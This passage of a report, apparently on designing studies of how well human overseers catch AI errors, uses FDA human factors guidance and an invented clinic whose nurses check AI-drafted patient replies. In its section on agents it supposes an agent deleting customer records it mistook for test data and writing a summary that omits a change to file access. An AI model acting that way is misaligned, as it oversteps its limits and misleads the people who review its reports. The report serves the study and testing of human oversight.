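| Possible use error | The nurse doesn't open the prescription, or misreads it. | She looks for false statements in the draft and finds none. | She finds the advice sensible and approves it. |
| Hazardous situation | The patient follows the instruction at home. | The patient waits at home with a high risk of stroke. | A patient with high potassium keeps taking tablets that raise it. |
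| Potential harm | Bone marrow failure | Disabling stroke | Cardiac arrest, and a breach of the other patient's privacy |
| Severity | 5 | 5 | 5 for the cardiac arrest, 3 for the breach |
| Critical? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk control | The software shows the prescription beside the draft. | The software sends messages with listed warning signs to a telephone queue. | The AI system can open only the record of the patient who wrote. |
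| Validation method | Simulated use with a planted wrong dose | Simulated use, and a question about signs of stroke | A technical test, and simulated use if mix-ups remain possible |

A team can fill in such a table by starting from each task and imagining how it might go wrong, a method called failure mode effects analysis. It can also use fault tree analysis, which starts from the harm and reasons backwards. A team that began with a patient's stroke might realise that her message could also sit unread all weekend, a danger that planting errors in drafts would not reveal. The FDA warns that use errors often surprise analysts, so the team should expect to add rows after watching nurses work. The FDA also recommends looking for known problems in complaint files, incident databases and reports on similar products.

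The risk control row can change what needs testing. The FDA, following an international standard on risk management, prefers to remove a hazard through design, then to add protective measures such as alerts, and only then to rely on warnings and training, which users can forget. A nurse's check is also a control on the AI system's errors, and it has much the same weakness as training because it depends on what she remembers and notices at the time. The clinic should therefore ask whether it can prevent an error altogether before it measures how well nurses catch it.

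In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a dialysis machine has identical connectors for fresh and used fluid, and a user swaps the two containers. The FDA's sample analysis requires no further user testing if the manufacturer fits connectors that physically can't join the wrong way, but it does require testing if the manufacturer only redesigns the labels. Similarly, the clinic could remove the wrong-patient error from its study if technicians showed that the AI system can't open anyone else's record.

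The FDA expects manufacturers to update the table as they discover new hazards. A new version of an AI model seems a good reason to do so, even when the FDA doesn't recommend submitting new test data. In one of Fiala and Maiorana's examples, a company changes the algorithm in software that detects lesions in the digestive tract but leaves the user interface alone. The FDA recommends only a short statement that the change doesn't affect human factors. This is a narrower view of the interface than the one suggested by the 2016 definition, which includes all the information a device transmits. Fiala clarifies in the FDA's transcript of the talk that the agency's guidance covers what companies submit, not how they should test. The new algorithm may miss different lesions, and a doctor who has learned where the old one was weak could now look in the wrong places, so anyone who relies on that doctor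 to catch errors should revisit the table.

### Tasks that leave little to observe

FDA guidance divides the use of a glucose meter into seven steps. An observer can watch a user insert the strip, prick a finger and apply the blood. But the last three steps, reading the number, interpreting it and deciding what to do, happen mostly in the user's head.

Almost all of a nurse's critical tasks are mental, such as comparing two doses, doubting a statement or deciding to look something up. If one nurse approves a correct draft after checking it carefully and another approves it without reading it, an observer sees the same click. A planted error can distinguish the two nurses, but it won't show why the second one missed it.

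Behavioural traces help to explain such misses. The FDA suggests automated recording for interactions that are subtle, complex or fast, and the clinic's software could log whether a nurse opened the prescription and how far she scrolled. The researchers shouldn't hide the prescription behind an extra click just to get a better log, because that would change the interface they are testing. The FDA also advises against timing tasks in a validation test unless speed matters clinically. Spending only four seconds on a long draft can help explain why a nurse missed an error, but a nurse who stops the wrong dose has caught it, however fast or slowly she worked.

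The FDA uses knowledge tasks to test understanding that matters but that observers can't see in users' behaviour. In its example, researchers ask participants about using a device in an oxygen-rich environment, which nobody should do, because staging that situation would be difficult and would probably reveal little. The questions should be open-ended and neutral. Asking a nurse "Which messages would make you phone the patient instead of writing?" tests whether she thinks of a drooping face, whereas "Is a drooping face a sign of stroke?" gives her the answer. The clinic should ask such questions after the last draft, because asking them earlier would remind nurses what to look for.

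A nurse may know something and still not use it. In another of the FDA's hypothetical cases, several people skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger. They have read the warning and understand the risk of infection, so they would have passed a written test, but they say "that's just not how I do it". If a nurse misses the drooping face in the simulated inbox but can then list every sign of stroke, the clinic has little reason to send her on a course about strokes and should look instead at her workload, the screen and her trust in the drafts.

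The FDA recommends that interviews start with general questions about the device, move on to each critical task, and then cover every use error the observers saw. They should also cover close calls, where a participant makes a mistake but recovers before it does harm. For example, a nurse might approve the methotrexate draft, hesitate, and withdraw it before it goes out. The clinic would want to know what made her go back, even though she caught the error.

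Participants sometimes blame the test for their mistakes. In the FDA's sample analysis, a user doesn't check a component's expiry date because he didn't expect the researchers to supply an expired one. The FDA classifies this as a test artefact, a mistake caused by unrealistic conditions, and requires no redesign. An oversight study can't accept this explanation so easily, because a nurse who says "I didn't expect the draft to be wrong" may be describing automation bias, and she may not expect errors in her normal work either.

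### Three hard cases for the definition

The FDA wrote its definition for devices that can injure people, but under the EU AI Act, human oversight is also meant to reduce risks to fundamental rights. An AI system that wrongly rejects a job applicant does no physical harm, and the applicant is neither a patient nor a user. The definition still works if it covers anyone the output affects and the severity scale includes losses such as a job, a university place or privacy. In the wrong-patient case, a reply that reveals someone's HIV status to a neighbour could warrant a 5 for the breach of privacy alone, because the disclosure can't be undone.

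It is difficult to decide who should set the severity scale. A company that makes recruitment software, for example, has an interest in rating a lost interview as minor. It would be better to involve people who represent the applicants, and to ask how much of an applicant's life the decision affects and whether she can get it reversed in time.

Harm that builds up over many small errors is harder to cover with a critical task, because no single mistake is serious. Suppose a patient of the invented clinic writes five times about a cough, and each time the AI system suggests waiting another week. Five nurses each approve one draft. Each draft is reasonable by itself, but together the drafts delay a cancer diagnosis by more than a month. One nurse could read the earlier messages before approving the latest reply, so the clinic can define that as a critical task. The planted error would be the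 fifth draft, with the other four in the patient's record.

When an AI's errors are spread over many people, checking individual cases is unlikely to reveal them. An AI grader might take half a point from every pupil who writes in a second language, and a teacher who checks one exercise at a time would have almost no chance of noticing. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026), the economist Rigissa Megalokonomou warns that uncorrected errors quickly become serious across thousands of pupils and classrooms. The critical task in this case is reviewing results in bulk. Researchers would test the reviewer by planting a pattern in several hundred grades and seeing whether she finds it.

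The third hard case is an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out a series of actions. The nurse gets a finished draft and a button to approve it, but the overseer of an agent has to decide when to look. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers who use agents to write code. They found four forms of oversight work, which can serve as a rough task analysis:

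- Before giving the agent a task, developers set its limits, for example by listing things it must never delete.
- They draft a plan with the agent and divide large tasks into small ones.
- While the agent works, they can read its log and stop it. They rarely did this, and most never actively looked at the agent's reasoning.
- When it finishes, they review the code.

A study that gave developers finished code and asked them to find the error would test only the last of these. Worse, it would remove the decision about when to look. For example, an agent might work for 40 minutes and, after 15, delete customer records that it has mistaken for test data. A developer who finds the damage at the end has noticed the error too late to catch it. To measure the catch rate, the researchers would have to give her other work, let her check the log at any time, and record whether she does so and stops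 the agent before the deletion. If she had forbidden deletions before the agent started, the records would be safe even though she had noticed nothing. The researchers should count that as successful prevention, separately from catches.

Dhanorkar and colleagues also describe four shortcuts that developers take when they review an agent's work. Each is a possible use error and suggests an AI error to plant in the study.

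| Shortcut | Planted error that would test it |
|---|---|
| The developer checks the agent's plan and assumes that it followed the plan. | The agent departs from the approved plan in one file. |
| She accepts code that passes its tests. | The code fails in a situation that the tests don't cover. |
| She skims the changes and the agent's summary of them. | The summary omits a change to who can open customer files. |
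| She trusts the agent in areas she doesn't know. | The agent uses an unfamiliar software library in an unsafe way. |

One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," the developer told the researchers. Any log would record this as a thorough review. Others adjusted their effort to the stakes, reading every line of code for a shared production system but letting the agent "run wild" on a demonstration. So the same review can be a critical task in one project but not in another.

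Dhanorkar and colleagues didn't measure catch rates, so the interviews can't show how often these shortcuts let errors through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most participants gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly. People who leave an agent running for hours may have to monitor it more closely, or may find monitoring even harder. The FDA recommends watching users in their own workplaces as well as interviewing them, and a team testing overseers of agents would need to do both.

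### Natural errors and planted errors

Once the clinic knows its critical tasks, it needs drafts with errors that test them. The most realistic errors are those the AI system has already made. But a file of complaints and corrected drafts leaves out every error that nobody noticed, so a study based on it would probably overestimate how often the nurses catch errors.

To avoid this problem, the clinic could have experts check a random sample of drafts slowly, with the full medical record open. Finding eight serious errors would require reading about 1,600 drafts, which would take about 53 hours at two minutes each. This is practical because the clinic can show the same eight errors to all 15 nurses. The sample may still contain four wrong doses and no mix-up between patients, so the clinic will have to plant the rare errors itself.

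Planted errors let researchers choose exactly what to test, but they may not resemble the AI system's own mistakes, which training can make unusually persuasive. Goulas and colleagues addressed this problem in their experiment with Greek teachers. A group of three educators, a psychologist and a communication specialist wrote the grading examples. The researchers then had ChatGPT-4o grade similar exercises and confirmed that it made the same kinds of mistakes. The invented clinic could make its planted errors realistic by taking a real error from one draft and recreating it in another, with a different patient and drug.

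### Mistakes inserted and information left out

The easiest way to plant an error is to change a number or a word, but Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, found that this can make a test too easy. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review the papers, including general models such as GPT-5.5 and two commercial review tools. In his first attempt, the models found the errors so easily that the test couldn't distinguish between them. He made it harder by deleting information, such as the sentence that explained how a study had calculated its main measure. Because the reviewers were all AI systems, the results don't directly show how many errors people would catch.

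In the final version, the best system found 71 of the 100 errors and the worst found 30. Together the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. For one of these, Litvak had removed a paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the one that worked.

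People probably have the same difficulty. A nurse can find a wrong dose by comparing the draft with the prescription. But when a draft fails to mention a drooping face, every sentence in it may be true, so she has to work out what a safe reply would contain and then notice that part of it is missing. The experiment by Biro and colleagues doesn't settle whether omissions are harder for people to catch, because most of the doctors missed both a misspelled drug name and the overlooked signs of a blood clot.

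Litvak's result has limits even for AI reviewers. He doesn't report how many of the 100 errors were omissions, so nobody can calculate what share of the omissions the systems found. He used an AI system to judge whether each review had identified a planted error, and he checked only some of the errors by hand. He also notes that nobody knows how closely his errors resemble those in real papers. Still, a clinic that planted only wrong numbers would not learn whether its overseers catch omissions, and one of its critical tasks involves an omission that could kill a patient.

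### Obvious and subtle errors

Errors also need to vary in how easy they are to spot, because the catch rate depends on the mix, as the EduPanel experiment showed. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors they classed as subtle, clear or blatant. A subtle numerical error was a difference in the second decimal place between a paper's abstract and its main text, and a blatant one was percentages that added up to more than 100.

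They planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and again the reviewers were AI systems. Most systems found more errors as the errors became more blatant. Each altered copy contained at most four errors, and the systems also reviewed a clean copy so the researchers could count false alarms. Litvak's test had no such control, and the systems that found more errors in it generally also made more comments.

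Zubeldia and colleagues call these levels "severity", but they don't mean what the FDA means by the word. A subtle error, such as a misplaced decimal point in a dose, can kill, and a blatant one may be as harmless as a garbled greeting. The clinic should first choose errors that would do serious harm, then vary how visible they are. Blatant errors are also useful, because a nurse who doesn't notice that a reply to Mrs Patel is addressed to Mr Jones is probably not reading the drafts at all.

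How easy an error is to see depends partly on where the evidence of it is. In the astrophysics papers, the best system found 91% of the numerical errors, which it could check with calculations. To find errors in how a paper described other research, a reviewer had to look up the cited work. The only system that always retrieved the cited papers found 47% of these errors, and no other system found more than 27%. In the machine learning papers, that system had no such advantage, possibly because the models had already been trained on the literature. A nurse faces a similar problem when the draft looks fine but a laboratory report contradicts it. The clinic should plant some errors that she can see in the draft, some that she can find only by opening another document, and some that she can recognise only from her training.

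### Errors in both directions

An AI system can be too strict or too lenient, and overseers may treat the two errors differently. To test this, Goulas and colleagues randomly assigned each teacher to one of four versions of their experiment, each pairing one of the two labels with one direction of error. They kept the proposed grade the same and reversed the direction of error by changing the number of correct answers, out of the pupil's five, from four to one.

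| Proposed grade | Average error in teachers' grades, colleague's label | Average error in teachers' grades, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Too low (5 instead of 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too high (5 instead of 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

The AI label had no significant effect when the proposed grade was too high, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.63 to 0.41 points. That includes the 0.3 points that Goulas and colleagues estimated, after adjustment, when the grade was too low, so this half of the experiment can't rule out an equally large effect. But when they analysed all the teachers together, the label's effect differed significantly between the two cases. Teachers also ended up further from the correct grade when the proposed grade was too high than when it was too low, with or without the AI label.

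To find out why, the researchers asked teachers to rate the grader's ability, intentions, fairness and responsibility, and how well they understood its reasoning. They conclude that a strict AI grader seems competent and accountable, which makes teachers reluctant to overrule it. "When it's being strict, people read that as competence," Megalokonomou told Monash Business School. Teachers don't give a lenient AI grader the same credit, so they correct it about as much as they would a colleague. In their analysis, perceived ability accounts for 73% of the label's effect on the harsh grade and perceived responsibility for 47%. These shares overlap because the researchers calculated each separately.

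The explanation is less certain than the difference it is meant to explain. Teachers gave their ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have been justifying their choice, and Goulas and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. They also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's whether the grade was harsh or lenient, though the gap was smaller when it was harsh. If teachers considered the AI less able than a colleague, it is hard to see how the AI label could have made a harsh grader seem more competent.

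A study with errors in only one direction could mislead. If Goulas and colleagues had tested only generous grades, they would have found no sign that the AI label mattered. The clinic might plant only drafts that wrongly reassure patients, because those errors come to mind first. But a draft that tells a patient to stop her blood thinner after a brief nosebleed could lead to a stroke, and nurses might approve it because it sounds cautious.

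### Establishing the right answer

Before planting an error, the researchers have to check that the original draft is correct. Otherwise a nurse may correct a real error that they missed, and the study will record it as a false alarm. Litvak didn't check his original papers for existing faults, so he couldn't tell which of the systems' other comments were right.

For the invented clinic, two clinicians from outside the study could review each draft independently, with the full record and no time limit. They shouldn't know which drafts contain planted errors. The researchers would keep an error only if both clinicians found the reply wrong, considered the possible harm serious and agreed on what a safe reply would need to include. If both miss an error, the researchers can show it to them afterwards before deciding whether to keep it. If the clinicians then agree that it is dangerous, it may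 be one of the most informative errors in the set. If they still disagree about whether it is wrong, it would be unfair to expect the nurses to know.

Zubeldia and colleagues used software to check each planted change before accepting it. The clinic could more simply compare each altered draft with its original to make sure nothing else has changed. Where the right answer is partly a matter of opinion, researchers can follow Goulas and colleagues, who repeated their analysis with the fair grade set one point higher and one point lower. Their main result held in both cases.

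A possible set of eight errors for the invented clinic would look like this:

| Planted error | Inserted or left out | Direction | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methotrexate every day instead of every week | Inserted | Too much treatment | Prescription |
| An epilepsy drug at half the prescribed dose | Inserted | Too little | Prescription |
| Advice to stop a blood thinner after a brief nosebleed | Inserted | Too little | Nurse's training |
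| Approval of ibuprofen without a warning about the patient's blood thinner | Left out | Too much | Medication list |
| No response to a drooping face | Left out | Too little | Patient's message |
| Renewal of an acne drug that causes birth defects, with no mention of the patient's pregnancy | Left out | Too much | Medical record |
| Another patient's normal potassium result, with advice to change nothing | Inserted | Too little | Laboratory report |
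| Another patient's thyroid result, with advice to double the dose | Inserted | Too much | Laboratory report |

If nurses catch the low dose of the epilepsy drug and miss the high dose of methotrexate, the clinic won't know whether the direction of the error or the drug explains the difference. It could prepare two versions of each dosing error for the same drug, one too high and one too low, and randomly give each nurse one of them.

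## Who should take part and how they are trained

The invented clinic now needs participants to look for its planted errors. These participants have to represent the intended users, who may form more than one group. Under the FDA's 2016 guidance, two sets of users are distinct when their characteristics would probably affect how they interact with the device, or when they do different tasks with it. The minimum of 15 participants applies to each group separately.

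The FDA advises manufacturers to concentrate on differences between users that could change how they use the interface, such as age, literacy, poor eyesight or occupation. A nurse's authority to change a dose might also affect how she checks a draft, because if she has to phone a doctor first, she has a reason to accept a doubtful one.

The FDA also has rules about who can take part and how to prepare them:

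- The manufacturer's employees should stay out of the test, because they could bias the results. The exception is a device that only employees use, such as equipment for the company's own service technicians.
- Participants should live in the US if the results are meant to show that Americans can use the device safely. Clinical practice, language and units vary between countries. A blood glucose of 20 is dangerously low in the units that American clinics use and dangerously high in the British ones.
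- Participants should get the same training as real users, in content, format and delivery. If most users would get little or none, participants should get none, or the test will involve better-prepared people than the job will.
- Some time should pass between training and testing, because people forget. An hour's break is sometimes enough, and in other cases the FDA recommends a day or more.

None of the three changes that Research Collective lists in the August 2026 revision concerns participants or training.

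The rule about employees needs interpretation when an organisation builds its own AI system. If the invented clinic had built its own, its nurses would be both the developer's employees and the only possible users. The FDA's exception would then seem to apply, but the clinic should still leave out any nurse who helped build the system, because she might know where it tends to fail.

### Domain experts, specialists and lay users

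*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes domain experts, who know the subject well enough to judge the AI's output, from oversight experts, who have trained to detect AI failures. Many AI systems also have lay users who have nobody else to check the answers. The table shows the typical characteristics of each group.

| | Domain expert | Oversight specialist | Lay user |
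|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A nurse who checks drafts | An analyst who monitors a hospital's AI systems | A patient who asks a chatbot about chest pain |
| Subject knowledge | Good in her own field | Often limited | Usually little |
| Experience with this AI | Varies, since checking is one duty among many | Extensive, including its usual failures | Anything from none to daily use |
| Authority to override | Over single outputs, sometimes with a doctor's approval | Perhaps to suspend the system, but not to change a treatment | Complete, because she decides whether to follow the advice |
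| Time | A minute or two between other duties | Set aside for the job | Her own, unless it is an emergency |

A domain expert and an AI specialist may notice different things in the same output. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) includes an AI-generated answer about how researchers tested a set of microphones before using them. A scientist from the field noticed that the answer gave the tests in the wrong order, but a model developer missed this. This is only one example, but it shows why a hospital can't test its software team to estimate how often its nurses would catch errors.

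Laypeople can recognise some bad advice too. In *But it sounded confident*, 115 participants judged medical advice from a chatbot. The share who disagreed with inaccurate advice was often above 40% and reached 76.5% in one scenario. For accurate advice, it ranged from 3.5% to 29.6%. Participants were judging prepared scenarios, so the results don't show how many people would ignore bad advice when ill.

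Researchers also have to give participants the authority and time they would have in the real role. Gaube and colleagues include permission to intervene, relevant skills and willingness in an overseer's capability to act. If nurses can reject any draft with one click in the study but need a doctor's approval in practice, the study gives them more authority than they have at work, even though the researchers recruited the right people.

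### Whether experts catch more AI errors

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 259 Swedish doctors and medical students 21 photographs of eardrums. Participants diagnosed each image alone, then went through the whole set again with suggestions from an AI system. In fact there was no such system. One of the researchers had made up the suggestions, and three of them were wrong. The participants' accuracy on those three images was as follows:

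| Clinical experience | Correct without AI | Correct with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% |
| 6 to 10 years | 42% | 27% |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% |

The most experienced doctors did best with wrong suggestions, but they had also done best without them. Their accuracy fell by 20 percentage points, more than any other group's, but they lost just over a third of their correct answers, while the students lost about half. Across all groups, participants made 322 correct diagnoses of these three images before seeing the AI's suggestion, then switched to a wrong diagnosis in 174 of those cases (54%). Three images are too few for fine comparisons, and these three were harder than the rest even without the AI.

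Other experiments also find that experience partly protects people from being misled by AI errors. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, moderately experienced readers rated 24.8% of mammograms correctly after a wrong suggestion, only five percentage points more than beginners and far less than very experienced readers.

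The wider literature is less consistent. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies, 11 of which examined how expertise affected clinicians' use of AI advice. Four found that experts agreed with the AI less often than novices did, and seven found no clear relationship. Two studies found that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice. Only three of the 45 included nurses, so the invented clinic would have little evidence to draw on.

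An expert who agrees with the AI less often may also reject more good advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports that, among doctors looking for signs of cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet, experts were significantly more likely than non-experts to change a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one even though the AI's suggestion was correct. A study that compares experts with novices therefore needs both a catch rate and a false alarm rate for each group.

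Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested doctors on a task where medical knowledge couldn't help them. The doctors decided whether to give a drug to each of 60 imaginary patients with a made-up disease. They read that an AI system had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered, whatever their label, and the doctors saw the outcome after each decision. The 105 doctors still gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating was 50 for both. In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, but 118 doctors rated it at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second.

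Lay volunteers had made the same mistakes in an earlier study by Vinas and colleagues. This suggests that experts catch AI errors mainly because they know the subject, and that medical training doesn't make people generally better at doubting a machine. The evidence is indirect because the doctors and volunteers took part in separate studies. Vinas and colleagues point out that it may be reasonable to defer to an AI about an unfamiliar disease, although the doctors had seen enough recoveries to know better.

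The mix of experience among participants can change the measured catch rate. Suppose senior nurses catch 80% of planted errors and new nurses catch 40%. A study of 12 senior and three new nurses would produce a catch rate of 72%. If three quarters of the nurses on duty are new, the actual rate for nurses on duty would be 50%.

### Training and the gap before the test

Even a short warning can affect how people look at AI outputs. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had read that the AI could make mistakes later reported noticing some, compared with 81.6% of those who hadn't. These reports don't show that the warned participants caught more errors, but the difference is a good reason to use the clinic's real training course in the study, word for word. Adding a stern talk about automation bias would mean testing a course that the other nurses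 will never take.

After a bad result, the FDA accepts more training as a solution only if the manufacturer provides data showing that it reduces the risk enough. The clinic should follow the same rule and test the new course on nurses who haven't seen the planted errors.

How long to wait between training and testing is harder to decide. *Training Decay Selection for Medical Product Human Factors Validation Testing* (2019), the consultancy UserWise's protocol for an FDA-sponsored study, describes a plan to train people to use an insulin pump, test them immediately, and test them again after an hour, a day or a week. Another group would get no training. The protocol contains no results, but it explains that days or weeks often pass between training and first use, and that if researchers wait that long, fewer participants come back and those who do may be unusual. UserWise also asked four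 makers of injection devices what gap they used to represent a typical two-week delay. Their answers ranged from one day to the full two weeks.

The important delay for an overseer is the time until she meets a serious error. Suppose 25 nurses share the invented clinic's 10,000 drafts a year. Each checks 400 and meets a serious error about once every six months. In the meantime, she practises almost entirely on drafts with nothing seriously wrong. A test straight after lunch would reveal little about how well she would catch that error. The clinic probably can't wait six months to test her, but it could wait two weeks and hold both sessions during paid shifts so that few nurses drop out. It should skip the immediate test that UserWise planned, because a nurse who has just been through one set of planted errors will expect another.

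People can lose a good part of what they learned, though the amount depends on the skill. *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* estimates that novices kept 68% of their reduction in errors a year after a surgical course (95% confidence interval 25% to 92%). The clinic can't use this figure because stitching under a microscope is too different from checking drafts.

### Stand-ins, volunteers and jobs without a workforce

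Recruiting people online is much easier than taking nurses off a ward, but self-declared expertise can mean very little. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), participants judged whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowd workers who had declared expertise in English language got 68.5% right, compared with 69.0% for those who hadn't and 80.8% for a pilot group of local students. The declared experts probably did no better because the recruitment service, Prolific, hadn't made clear that "English language" meant linguistics. Vinas and colleagues also used Prolific but asked participants again whether they worked in healthcare and as doctors. The clinic could go further and check each nurse's registration.

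Even a nurse from another hospital may not know where to find prescriptions in this clinic's software. Crowd workers are suitable participants when crowd workers will do the actual job, such as checking an AI system that moderates online comments. Otherwise they are more useful for testing the instructions.

Simulated people cost even less, but they can be badly misleading. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports a study with 1,298 participants, some of whom used AI language models to identify a medical condition. The models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when researchers tested them alone, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, a failure that tests with simulated patients did not predict.

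Volunteers may be keener than the average employee, and it is hard to know which way that biases the results. An unusually conscientious nurse might open every prescription, while one who volunteers because she loves new technology might trust the drafts too much. Jackson and colleagues found that clinicians with negative attitudes to AI were less likely to agree with its recommendations, and one study linked greater trust in technology to more agreement. But Vinas and colleagues found no significant effect of attitudes in their first experiment. The clinic can avoid guessing by drawing names at random from the staff rota and recording how many nurses decline.

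Before the launch, every nurse is new to the AI system. After a year, she may have learned that it often mishandles blood thinners, or she may have stopped reading past the first line. Familiarity doesn't guarantee better checking, since in the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, knowledge of AI either had no effect on performance or made it worse. The clinic should therefore treat newcomers and long-term users as separate groups. It can test newcomers before the launch and should repeat the study later with experienced users and new planted errors.

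Some oversight jobs are so new that nobody has done them yet. Faas and colleagues asked people with backgrounds in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many fell back on ordinary grading and tried to check every test individually, which they found ineffective and frustrating. A catch rate from such a session would partly reflect what participants guessed the job to be.

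In that case, the employer should recruit from the people it would realistically hire, train them as planned and let them practise on other material until they have a settled way of working. The result will still be provisional. Dhanorkar and colleagues note that most experiments on AI oversight use artificial checking tasks, so there is little evidence about how people settle into such jobs. Once it has hired real staff, the employer should test them too.

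### What participants know that the AI doesn't

A representative group of overseers can still produce a catch rate that won't last, because the AI may improve while the overseers' knowledge stays the same. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Overseers catch some errors only because they know something that the AI doesn't.
2. A stronger AI will know most of those things and will stop making those errors.
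3. Overseers will find it harder to recognise the errors that remain.
4. Therefore, overseers will catch a smaller share of the stronger AI's errors than participants caught in the study.

The first premise is plausible and fits the reanalysis by Recchia and colleagues, which suggested that people answered what they knew and otherwise deferred to the AI. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* provides some evidence for the second. It sorted 928 wrong answers from seven older models by cause. Missing knowledge accounted for 19.3% of GPT-3.5's errors and 32.3% of Gemini 1.0 Pro's, but at most 4.2% of the errors by each of the three stronger models.

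The third premise is the weakest. More than 90% of each stronger model's errors came from ignoring or misinterpreting important clues in the case. A doctor can notice that the AI has overlooked a symptom without knowing more medicine than it does, but she has to read the case carefully. In other tasks, the overseer may lack the expertise to judge the AI's work. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of correct and flawed solutions for testing oversight methods, found that models sometimes outperformed human experts, particularly on a set of difficult medical questions. It concludes that simple human checking becomes less reliable as AI takes on more specialised work.

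As a made-up example, suppose 30 of the clinic's 50 serious errors a year come from gaps in the AI's medical knowledge and 20 from misreading the record. The nurses catch 80% of the first kind and 40% of the second, so they stop 32 errors, a catch rate of 64%. If a new model closes all the knowledge gaps but misreads the record as often as before, the nurses stop only 8 of 20 errors, and their catch rate falls to 40%.

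Patients are still safer, because 12 serious errors reach them instead of 18. But the clinic may keep relying on the old 64% catch rate, which would make it underestimate the risk of adding more messages. If it doubled the number of messages because the new model seemed so good, it would expect about 14 errors to get through, but 24 would.

The argument fails where overseers will always have information that the AI lacks. For example, a nurse may have heard a patient slur her words at the front desk an hour ago, which the AI system could not infer from medical knowledge. This advantage depends on what the system can access, so the nurse may lose it if the clinic gives the system recordings of conversations at the desk. The argument is also weak when she can find the error by comparing the draft with a prescription, because that requires time and attention more than superior knowledge.

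Researchers can prepare for a stronger model by reporting separate catch rates for errors that take medical knowledge to spot, errors that overseers can check against a document, and errors that only local information reveals. If nearly all the catches depend on medical knowledge, the clinic should be especially quick to repeat the study after a model update.

### Recruiting the nurses

The invented clinic could have three groups of nurses check drafts:

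| Group | What would change how they check | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| General nurses who answer messages during the day | They can open the full record and ask a doctor down the corridor. | They are the 15 participants in the planned study. |
| Agency nurses who cover nights and weekends | They don't know the patients and may wait an hour for a doctor to call back. | They don't check drafts until 15 of them have taken part in a separate test. |
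| Diabetes nurses | They know more about insulin and can change some doses themselves. | They also need a test of their own, with recruits from similar clinics if there are too few. |

If the clinic combined the three groups, with five nurses from each, a good result from the diabetes nurses could hide a poor one from the agency nurses. An agency nurse might be working alone on a Sunday when the most dangerous draft arrives.

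For the planned study of general nurses, the recruitment criteria could be:

- The nurse is registered, answers patient messages at least twice a week and would check AI drafts after the launch.
- She hasn't used this AI system, helped to choose or configure it, seen the planted errors or taken part in an earlier study of it.
- At least four participants have less than two years' experience as a nurse, and at least four have more than ten, adjusted if the clinic's workforce looks different.
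- Nurses with dyslexia or colour blindness can take part, as they will be checking drafts too.
- The researchers draw names at random within each band of experience and offer paid time during a normal shift. Managers don't choose the participants or see individual results.

Each nurse would take the clinic's standard course and return two weeks later for the test. If the clinic later gives the job to medical assistants, it can't rely on the nurses' results. The FDA's process for medical devices reflects the same concern. In the flowchart that Fiala and Maiorana presented, a manufacturer that changes the intended users or their training can't just submit a short statement that human factors are unaffected, but has to consider whether the change affects any critical tasks.

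## Formative studies and the final validation study

Before the invented clinic tests its 15 nurses, it should have a few other nurses try the software, then fix the problems they run into. These early trials, called formative studies, are meant to improve the design. If a nurse gets lost and misses every error, the team learns what to repair. The validation study comes last and tests whether the finished design is safe to use, so the same result there would be evidence that it isn't.

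The table compares the two kinds of study, following the FDA's recommendations.

| | Formative study | Validation study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Preferably intended users. Employees can take part, but they may know the product too well or hesitate to criticise it. | Intended users, with employees excluded in all but rare cases |
| Prototype | Anything from a rough mock-up to nearly finished software | The final design, with its final instructions and training |
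| Thinking aloud | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
| Questions during the task | The researcher can interrupt to discuss a problem. | The researcher doesn't interfere, and asks questions afterwards. |
| What may change afterwards | Anything. The team revises the design and tests it again. | Ideally nothing. If the team has to fix a dangerous flaw, it tests the fix. |

Thinking aloud means that participants say what they are thinking as they work. It suits formative studies of oversight because much of the checking is mental. If a nurse says that the AI must have copied the dose from the record, she reveals an assumption that no log would show. The FDA rules the technique out in validation tests because people don't behave that way in actual use. It could distort overseers' behavior especially, since a nurse who has to describe how she checks a draft will probably check it more carefully.

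A formative study also gives a poor estimate of how common a problem is. The FDA warns that participants may be unrealistically careful or well trained, and that the prototype may differ from the final product. The clinic should use the study to find problems to fix, and ignore the catch rate.

### When a validation study becomes a formative one

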